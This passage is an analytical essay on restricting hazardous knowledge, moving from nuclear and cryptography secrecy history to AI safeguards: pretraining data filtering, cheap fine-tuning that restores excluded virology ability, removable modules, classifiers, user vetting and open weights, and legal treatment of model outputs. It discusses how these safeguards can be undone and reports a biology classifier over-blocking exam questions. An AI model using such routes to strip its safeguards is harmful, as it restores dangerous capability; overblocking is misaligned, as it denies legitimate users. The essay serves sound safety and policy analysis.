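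Admitting more users raises the risk of a leak. If each user has a 0.5% chance of leaking the material in a given year, 20 users have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and 200 users have a 63% chance. This rate is also invented, and stolen passwords would add to it. After a leak, the owner can cut off the user, sue for breach of contract and perhaps have the files removed from a website, but the agreement doesn't bind strangers who have already copied them. The harm from a leak depends on the material. Developers could patch their screening software again if the Paraphrase data escaped, but protecting people against a leaked virus design would require a vaccine, which is slow to develop and distribute.

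Microsoft has dealt with leaks from vetted users. It runs a programme that gives selected security companies advance details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare defences. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. In July 2025, hackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time that members received the details. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked them but never publicly confirmed a source. In August 2025 it stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get a written description when the patch comes out.

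## How well restriction works against ideas

A few well-documented cases show how long restrictions have delayed the spread of an idea, and whom they held up.

| Knowledge | Kept from | Layer | How long it held | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-key cryptography | Everyone outside the intelligence agencies | Possibility | 1970–76 | Rediscovery |
| Public-key cryptography | Everyone outside the intelligence agencies | Design | 1973–77 | Rediscovery |
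| Atomic bomb | Soviet Union | Design | Lost before the first test in July 1945 | Spies |
| Atomic bomb | General public | Design | 1945–66 at most | Reconstruction from published sources |
| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union | Principle | 1951 to about 1954 | Probably rediscovery |
| Hydrogen bomb | General public | Principle | 1951–79 | Reconstruction and publication |
| European uranium centrifuges | Pakistan | Design and some skill | Until 1975 | An employee took it home |

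### A British secret that outsiders rediscovered

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. It is hardly hazardous, since it now protects online banking and shopping, but it is a rare case of a discovery made once in secret and once in public, with exact dates for both.

James Ellis worked for the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought secure communication was impossible without a shared key, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do it. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report on secure phone calls, in which the recipient added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards. The scheme was impractical, but it showed that a shared key wasn't always necessary. In bed one night, Ellis proved in a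 few minutes that a similar system for ordinary encrypted messages was possible in theory.

The proof appeared in an internal paper in January 1970. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another two months later.

In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, publicly suggested the same possibility. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. The possibility had stayed secret for nearly six and a half years, and the first working design for about three and a half. CESG had taken almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. Outsiders took ten months to get from the public suggestion to RSA, probably because many more mathematicians could work on a published problem.

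GCHQ gained little from its head start because it decided that Cocks's method was too expensive to use at the time, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. The agency didn't reveal that it was first until 1997, as NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* confirms. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim. Outsiders could rediscover the mathematics, but they couldn't work out from it who had found it first, so that secret lasted 20 years longer.

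### Bomb designs from published sources

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of countries might follow the first four nuclear powers. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing how much published science would help those countries. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb without using classified information. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year.

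According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory let the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by raising an eyebrow. They completed their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, later told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

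The experiment showed that secrecy no longer kept a small, capable team from designing a basic atomic bomb, but not that anyone with access to a library could build one. The laboratory had selected the physicists carefully, and Frank doubted that just any three could have done it. Fulton (1967), in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, told colleagues at the State Department that they also had the laboratory's computers to run calculations. The journalist Oliver Burkeman, who interviewed Dobson and Selden in 2003, reported that when they wanted to test part of their design, they described the test on paper and received results from inside the laboratory some days later. A country starting from nothing would have no experienced weapons laboratory to provide such results.

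Nobody built the bomb. The team reported that the main expense would be producing plutonium, which would require several hundred staff and plants costing about $60 million. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a similar, earlier project from just after the war, in which nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile.

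The best-known reconstruction is by John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb for a course on arms control in 1976. All of his sources were public, but the government classified the finished paper, according to Time. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that Phillips wanted to show that plutonium needed better protection, since even a below-average physics student could design a weapon. Phillips's paper got an A and made him famous. But Lange notes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon* that Phillips had guessed at one part of the design, and that people argued for months about whether it would work.

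Phillips showed that a student could find and combine the public information. Nobody knows whether his design would have exploded, since it was never tested and he had no plutonium. Livermore's result is better evidence because experienced designers assessed it, though outsiders can't check their assessment. The Energy Department still withholds most of the report, including the list of books and articles that the physicists read.

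### What spying did for the Soviet bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of an American one. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that Yuly Khariton, who led the design work, acknowledged the copying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a description of the bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a collection of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, recounts that after the war a Soviet physicist who worked on the stolen material found about 10,000 pages of reports in safes.

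The documents obtained by spying probably saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. In 1951, a committee of the US Congress had put the saving at 18 months or more. Neither estimate can be tested, but there are good reasons to think that the saving was modest. Soviet officials feared that the material was a trick, so their scientists had to check it. Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb would work, and the Soviet project was short of uranium, which the documents could not fix. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the project, reportedly told Khariton that the uranium found in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year, which would be nearly as much as all the spying saved.

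Scientific American describes the first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in 1953, as an original invention. The second, tested in 1955, used a principle close to the one the Americans had found in 1951, and historians have argued ever since about where the Soviets got it. At a discussion reported by the Harvard Gazette (2009), Holloway found independent invention persuasive. He thought earlier information from Fuchs might have helped inspire the idea, but saw no real evidence that a later spy had supplied it. Andrei Sakharov, one of the inventors, thought the Soviets had reached the idea independently but wasn't sure. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) concludes that spying helped the early Soviet work but that many important ideas were independent.

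The same principle therefore stayed secret from a state with excellent physicists for about three years, and from the general public for 28 years, until the *Progressive* affair. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* traces its later spread to the internet and children's textbooks.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972 that served Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and soon took charge of Pakistan's enrichment programme. He had also seen the machines and talked to the people who made them, so he brought back some of their skill. The list of suppliers was perhaps as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could buy many of the parts it couldn't make. Pakistan could probably build a weapon by the late 1980s, and it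 tested several in 1998.

From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge designs, parts and advice to other countries. Their customers had much less success than Pakistan. Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges and received documents on weapon design, but had not enriched any uranium by the time it gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran first bought from the network in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Politics and foreign pressure account for part of the delay, but both countries had the designs for years without being able to use them.

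The physicist R. Scott Kemp draws almost the opposite lesson from the history of centrifuges. In a 2014 article, he argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help, since small teams had done so before with modest resources. If Kemp is right, poor management may have held back Khan's customers more than the difficulty of the machines did, and a better-run programme might not need a network.

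### What instructions leave out

At the briefings on the Nth Country Experiment, Frank recalled a common postwar belief that someone could pass on the secret of the bomb "on a few pieces of paper". Frank thought most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea in a 1995 article based partly on interviews with weapons designers. They argued that design depends on tacit knowledge, especially the ability to judge whether a new device will work. Young designers learn this judgment from senior colleagues who criticize their proposals. Dobson and Selden had no such criticism, and didn't learn whether their bomb would work until they had finished briefing the laboratory.

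Popular accounts tend to overlook this kind of skill. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* criticizes the familiar story of a few brilliant physicists for leaving out the metallurgists who refined the plutonium and the technicians who kept the laboratory running.

If written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took four from the start of its crash programme, even with Fuchs's information, and Britain took almost six from its decision in January 1947, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this sort of comparison as evidence of tacit knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both countries were poorer than the United States and had to build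 their own reactors and factories. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons, the skill could die out within a generation or so. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to partly reinvent them, though with the advantage of knowing that they had worked.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). A plant in Kazakhstan took years to reproduce an anthrax weapon that military scientists had developed elsewhere, despite having their written procedures and help from experienced staff. Secrecy inside the Soviet programme made such transfers harder because it kept scientists from learning what colleagues at other sites knew.

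Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and still failed with biological weapons. It sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 without making anyone seriously ill, though its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, found that the cult's scientists had struggled with practical skills. But the 1993 attack also failed for the simpler reason that the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. The case is only partly reassuring, because a group that learned those skills and happened to get a dangerous strain might have killed many people.

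### Whether the skill barrier is falling

These studies all describe older technology, and laboratories can now buy much of the skill involved. They can order finished DNA that a graduate student might once have spent months assembling, and some companies run experiments for customers over the internet. The team that rebuilt horsepox needed about six months and $100,000, and a World Health Organization committee noted that the work had not required exceptional skill. However, the scientist in charge was an expert on related viruses and may not have been the best judge of what a beginner would find hard.

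Instructions have also improved, because an AI model can answer questions about why an experiment went wrong. In a 2025 test of practical virology problems, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. The questions were meant to cover knowledge that seldom appears in papers, so the result suggests that some supposedly tacit knowledge can be written down.

An AI model that gives good answers does not necessarily help someone do the work. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks related to building a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit,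 and current models are much stronger than those it tested. The results suggest that lack of laboratory skill was a real barrier in 2025, but it is risky to assume that the barrier is still as high.

### Why controls on artefacts last longer

When governments dismantled the Khan network, they could account for its equipment more easily than for its weapon designs. In October 2003, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In January 2004, the United States flew equipment from Libya's nuclear programme to Tennessee, where officials could count it. Investigators found electronic copies of weapon designs on computers belonging to network members in Switzerland. The Swiss government destroyed those files, but nobody could say how many other copies existed.

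Few physical objects are easier to control than fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Producing it takes large plants that inspectors can often find, and a country that gives away a kilogram no longer has it. The National Security Archive calls access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Keeping bomb designs secret allows time to set up controls on the material and adds a second obstacle if somebody steals it.

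Screening DNA orders is a weaker barrier. A supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence, but the customer can try another supplier or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Many pathogens also occur in nature, and a single sample can multiply. Secrecy about a new method may still give suppliers time to update their screening, as it did in the Paraphrase Project. Exploiting a software flaw requires no scarce material, so secrecy is useful mainly because it gives time to repair the flaw.

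Zhang and Henderson suggest that governments shift effort from limiting information to controls further downstream, which may do more good if ordinary people get AI models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. That is sensible for nuclear weapons, where the downstream controls are strong. Secrecy is a poor barrier, but where downstream controls are also weak, giving it up would leave only those controls.

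### The secrets nobody hears about

The table includes only secrets that came out, which makes secrecy look less effective than it is. Other secrets from the same years may still be safe, and outsiders cannot count them.

The bias can be large. Suppose a government creates 100 secrets at once, each with an expected life of 20 years under the constant-rate survival model. After ten years, about 39 of them will have come out, after an average of 4.6 years. A historian who studied those 39 would conclude that secrets last less than five years. The correct estimate adds up the years each of the 100 has stayed secret so far, about 787 in total, and divides by the 39 that came out, which gives about 20 years. A historian outside the government can't calculate this without knowing how many secrets remain.

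The 1970 Pentagon panel that estimated classified information would stay secret for one to five years may have relied too much on secrets that had leaked. Vannevar Bush's favourite example has the opposite problem, because he picked a secret that had lasted. Gross's study of wartime secrecy orders is better evidence because it didn't select inventions by whether they had leaked. It found little sign of leaks into print.

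Some failures also go unnoticed. A spy's employer has good reason to keep quiet, so the original owner may keep guarding a secret that a rival has had for years. The American public didn't learn until the mid-1990s that Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, had also passed information to the Soviet Union. According to Physics Today, even the Soviet test of 1949 might have gone undetected if the United States hadn't set up its long-range detection system in time.

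### Signs of failure and when to lift a restriction

A secret's owner therefore needs to look for signs of failure instead of waiting for an announcement. One sign is that outsiders start asking the right question, as Diffie and Hellman did ten months before RSA appeared. Another is that companies repeatedly come across the secret in their own research. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes this happening from the 1960s with centrifuges and laser fusion. Unusual purchases can show that somebody has moved from reading to building. In 1978 a British member of Parliament asked about electrical equipment that a company was selling to Pakistan, and the equipment turned out to be for Khan's centrifuges.

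Restricting information may draw attention to it. According to Physics World's review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the more officials tried to hide bomb designs, the more interest they created. It is also worth tracking how many people inside the organization know the information. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* suggests that officials could consider releasing some kinds of information once more than a set number of authorized people have it.

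The most direct way to check whether outsiders could work out a secret is to repeat the Livermore experiment on a small scale. The secret's owner gives a few capable outsiders the public literature, keeps them away from the secret and sees how far they get. The work has to be done securely, since success would create another copy of the hazardous knowledge. The outsiders can also report where they found useful clues, as Dobson and his colleagues did.

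Quist explains that officials usually review technical secrets periodically, because they can't predict when a rival will catch up. Some secrets can instead have a release event, such as the deployment of a weapon whose capabilities everyone will then be able to see. For a software flaw, the event might be that most users have installed the patch. At each review, the owner could ask:

1. Whom is the restriction still supposed to stop, and which layer do they lack?
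2. How much work would disclosure save them now?
3. What will defenders do with more time?
4. What are honest users losing in the meantime?

The owner should lift the restriction if the people it is meant to stop already have the knowledge or could easily get it, or if a defence has removed most of the danger. Otherwise, it should stay only while the harm it is likely to prevent before the next review is greater than what honest users will lose. Part of a finding may qualify for release before the rest, so the owner can release the principle and keep the design restricted.

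The fourth question matters even when all the users work for the same government. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter from another volume of Quist's handbook, describes how secrecy contributed to the British navy's choice of an inferior system for aiming its guns in 1912–13. That choice hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

The amount of work saved can't alone decide whether to restrict information, as bomb designs show. The Livermore team needed only three person-years to produce a design, well under the Manhattan Project's threshold of 15, so that rule, read literally, would have allowed the government to publish a bomb design in 1967. The case for secrecy is still strong because the harm could be enormous, some potential users are much less capable than the Livermore physicists, and few honest people need the details.

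Public-key cryptography leads to the opposite conclusion. Anyone could read about the method by the end of 1977, so GCHQ's secrecy no longer kept the mathematics from anybody. Ellis writes that cryptographers normally reveal such secrets only after clearly showing that secrecy has no further benefit. Under that standard, GCHQ waited another 20 years to release the papers.

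## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of AI models and their answers

GCHQ could lock its discovery in a safe because it existed as a few internal papers. An AI model's knowledge is spread across billions of weights, and no single place in them contains a given fact. So nobody can cut a dangerous paragraph out of a finished model the way the biosecurity board wanted to cut details from the bird flu papers.

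A model also weakens two barriers that remain after facts become public. Howard Morland had to search publications and question scientists to work out the design of the hydrogen bomb, but a model can combine scattered facts on almost any subject in minutes. It can also help a user with some of the practical work that papers leave out.

How much AI models help beginners depends on the task. When Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, people who used it to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Scale AI and SecureBio reported in 2026 that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners without them. But in the Active Site trial, which put beginners in a laboratory, AI help made no clear difference to how many completed the core work. The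 models of 2025 apparently helped people much more with planning than with carrying out a plan.

Developers can apply safeguards when they choose a model's training data, when the model answers, and when they decide who may use it, but all of these are imperfect.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They can predict what a mutation will do or propose new sequences, which is useful for designing vaccines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The obvious precaution is to leave virus sequences out of their training data.

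EvolutionaryScale, an American company, filtered the training data for the small, downloadable version of its protein model ESM3. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the company removed data on viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, took a similar approach with Evo 2, the DNA model described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It trained the model on about 9 trillion DNA letters but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

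Both exclusions worked as intended in the models as released. Bloomfield and colleagues note that ESM3 became noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers found no correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked.

A harder test is to train a released model further, which is called fine-tuning. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next letter in a sequence. Random guessing among the four DNA letters gives a perplexity of 4. Before fine-tuning, Evo 2 scored 3.83 on the 12 unfamiliar viruses, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning lowered this to 3.55. A comparison model fine-tuned on viruses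 that infect bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

The team also checked whether the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although none had been trained on data about that virus. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so fine-tuning had restored some ability. A specialist program that people could already use scored 0.8.

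Wei, Che and colleagues also tested Evo 2 and found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, 2025). GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

Black and colleagues couldn't say how much of the lost ability had come back, because nobody had trained an Evo 2 with the viruses included. To allow such a comparison, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, a group from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, trained their own protein models with and without viral data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), reports that the filter worked better on larger models.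 As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

Most of the effect, though, came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even on the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding the data, but most viral sequences are already public. The group tested prediction, not the ability to cause harm. It withheld its models and fine-tuning code because the result might itself be an information hazard.

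The models learned little about virus families that were missing from their training data, so withholding new data on a family, as the Biosecurity Data Levels could do, may keep future models weak on it. Filtering public data out of one model is much less effective, because anyone can add the data back with further training.

### Filtering text

Language models learn from web pages, books and scientific papers, where hazardous material is mixed with everything else. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a filter that works in two steps:

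1. A program checks each document against a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. Over 90% of documents pass and need no further review.
2. A small AI model reads the rest and decides which ones to remove.

The second step used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped that step and removed every document that failed the first check, about 8% of the total.

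The researchers then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

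Maiwald and colleagues are more skeptical, estimating that undoing this filter would take under $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agree that more computing is cheap but argue that good data is expensive, since the harmless questions and texts they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Who is right probably depends on the subject. Virus sequences are ready to use in public databases, while much of the practical knowledge needed to make a weapon has never been collected in one place.

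A more basic limit of filtering is that the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and many AI systems can now search the web for such passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the passage themselves. Their reply is fair for a plain fact, but less convincing when the passage needs explaining. A very capable model might also work out some missing facts from related science, and experiments on small models can't show how often that would happen.

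O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running the model on its own computers could make use of this limit. It could leave hazardous texts out of training, keep them in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users.

### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Leaving virology out of a model also deprives vaccine developers of it. A company could train a separate model for them, but training a large model is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a single model with removable parts.

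One method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, always learns from training text about virology, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialized knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can later switch off for ordinary users.

The team tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. With a module switched off, the model performed much like one that had never seen the subject, and was about as hard to teach the subject through a limited amount of fine-tuning. One training run produced five versions of the model, using a fifth of the computing needed to train them separately. The method worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

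A developer could publish the main model and keep the sensitive modules private. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding parts undermines the purpose of an open release, and that distributing them securely becomes impractical with larger models or more access levels. The first objection seems weak if the alternative is releasing nothing. The second is more serious because any vetted user who receives a module could leak it.

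### Screening requests and answers

A company that runs its own model can also use a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, to read the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and estimate whether they are hazardous. The company can then block the exchange, send the request to a weaker model or refer it to a person.

Private companies have difficulty screening AI conversations for nuclear weapons knowledge because some of what they should look for is classified. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that didn't reveal classified details. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from ones about nuclear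 energy, medicine or policy.

In tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. This is a good result, but the test was small. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company used just over 300 prompts, all artificial to protect users' privacy. The overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts could still get all 80 right.

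When real threats are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can flag mostly harmless conversations. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear topics are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb-maker can be hard to tell apart.

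Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to a share of real conversations. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

In early 2025, Anthropic described a version of its broader classifiers that raised computing costs by about 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. By January 2026, the company had a version that added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of requests.

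Such averages can hide a heavy burden on one profession. When Anthropic released its more capable Fable 5 model in 2026, it deliberately made the biology classifier strict. Anthropic expected it to block many legitimate biology questions and send them to a less capable model, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In one informal test by an outsider, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 academic exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use because the tester chose the mix of subjects, but the biology results suggest that teachers of the subject would have been affected.

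In computer security, defenders and attackers can make the same request. Anthropic intends Fable 5's safeguards to block only help that could do harm, not low-risk, routine defensive work. But the classifier bases its decision on the text, which often doesn't reveal who is asking. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model.

### Checking the users

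Companies can allow more if they know who the user is. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's January 2026 framework for biological AI tools bases user checks on the tool's risk and the kind of access, such as hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers and users send it requests.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through hosted access |
| --- | --- | --- |
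| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

At level 2, an institutional email address may be enough to get the full model. Someone who wants a level 3 model might join a video call or show an identity document, and also provide evidence of scientific work. For a level 4 model, the provider would also check the project, for instance by looking at the grant or contacting a colleague. NTI gives the example of a level 4 model that developers trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on different variants.

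The terms for hosted access are easier because the provider can watch for unusual use, keep the safeguards in place and cut someone off. Hosting can also help honest users who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves. The main practical problem is staffing, since a university laboratory that releases a tool may have nobody to check applicants five years later. NTI wants funders to pay for shared platforms that would check them instead.

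In 2026, AI companies began using similar checks for their models' strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview. In February, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets security professionals verify their identity and use its models with fewer restrictions. Vetting suits this field fairly well because many defenders work for known organizations and can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

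The advantage is temporary. Maiwald and colleagues warn that open-weight models may spread dual-use abilities a few months after the leading models gain them. A delay of a few months helps people patching software more than it helps people developing vaccines.

### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so releasing one changes what each safeguard can do.

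| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | After it releases the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model learned | Lasts until someone adds the data back |
| Classifier | Screens every exchange | Works only if the user chooses to run it |
| Identity checks | Keep out or suspend users | Cover only people who download from the developer |
| Monitoring | Can reveal misuse | The developer sees nothing |
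| Later corrections | Reach everyone | Old copies stay in use |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model overnight, but it can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded. The decision to release weights is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because one developer who is optimistic about the risks can release them even if all the others decide not to.

Still, there are good reasons to release weights. The Arc Institute had published Evo 2, so outsiders could test its virus filter and discover how weak it was. With a closed model, they would have needed the developer's permission or had to trust the developer's tests. Scientists can also adapt open models to their work and repeat one another's results.

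Open models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on confidential records without sending them to a company, and vaccine researchers can keep using one during an outbreak even if a provider's classifier would have blocked them. O'Brien and colleagues list transparency and less concentrated power among the benefits. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, they decide which scientists and countries to trust.

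Some developers restrict access to a model without withholding it entirely. EvolutionaryScale published the small version of ESM3 and offered the full version only through hosted access. Google DeepMind gives anyone online access to a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. A developer can also publish the code and data without the weights, which prevents most people from obtaining the model if training it is expensive enough.

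Testing a model thoroughly before release would help. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that tests during an embargo period should account for the abilities that extra biological data could add. Black and colleagues' results support this, because a test of the original Evo 2 would have missed the abilities that appeared after fine-tuning.

The case for keeping weights private is weakest when the model adds little to what people already have. On the one practical task that Black and colleagues tested, withholding Evo 2 would have protected nobody, because a better program already existed. Keeping weights private makes the most sense for a model trained on new, unpublished experiments with dangerous pathogens, since outsiders couldn't rebuild it from public data. NTI treats such data as a reason to raise a tool's risk level, and would allow open release only at the lowest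 level. That rule may be too strict for a low-risk model that others could cheaply reproduce, because access checks would burden honest users and barely slow anyone else.

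## Whether secrecy and export laws reach what an AI model writes

No developer's safeguards stop every hazardous answer, so it matters how the law treats the ones that get through. Suppose a user abroad asks a model hosted by an American company about a weapon, and the model's answer contains controlled weapons data. Nobody at the company has read the answer, and it hasn't been published in that form. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on the kind of weapon, who the user is and what the company knew.

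### Whether the answer is born secret

If the weapon is nuclear, the model's answer is probably Restricted Data, just as it would be if a person had written it. Under the government's reasoning in the *Progressive* case, this may be true even if the model only combined public facts. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a developer would be liable for such an answer. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to evaluate what its model writes.

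"High chance" seems too strong, because the crime requires at least a reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the company didn't know the answer existed. Zhang and Henderson reply that Judge Warren more or less inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the article. A court could make the same inference about a developer, especially one that had publicly warned that its models might help people build weapons.

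But the editors of *The Progressive* had read their article, and officials had told them what was wrong with it. Warren was also deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A general warning about future models is weak evidence that a company expected a particular answer to cause harm. If prosecutors used such warnings as evidence, companies would have good reason to stop publishing them.

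The government would have a stronger case if officials had told the company that its model was giving out Restricted Data and the company had done nothing. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction without waiting for the model to give more answers. But the order would have to describe what the model must not write, and an exact description might reveal the secret.

Zhang and Henderson also suggest that an open model's weights might be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, while for a hosted model with a working filter, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. This distinction makes practical sense but fits the Act poorly, because the Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, not by how hard it is to extract. If the weights contain Restricted Data, they contain it with or without a filter. The company could probably keep the weights, since the Act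 doesn't ban mere possession, but publishing them might be a crime.

The Energy Department's 1998 rule requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to personally sign any decision to classify private information, which they could not do for every answer a model writes.

The Act may also limit what states can do. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have made developers liable for some mass-casualty attacks carried out with their models' help, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have overridden the parts of such a bill that covered nuclear information, though the argument wouldn't apply to biological or chemical weapons. They want the federal government to publish clear thresholds and a process for checking models, because small developers lack the private contacts with officials that large ones have.

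### Who exports an answer

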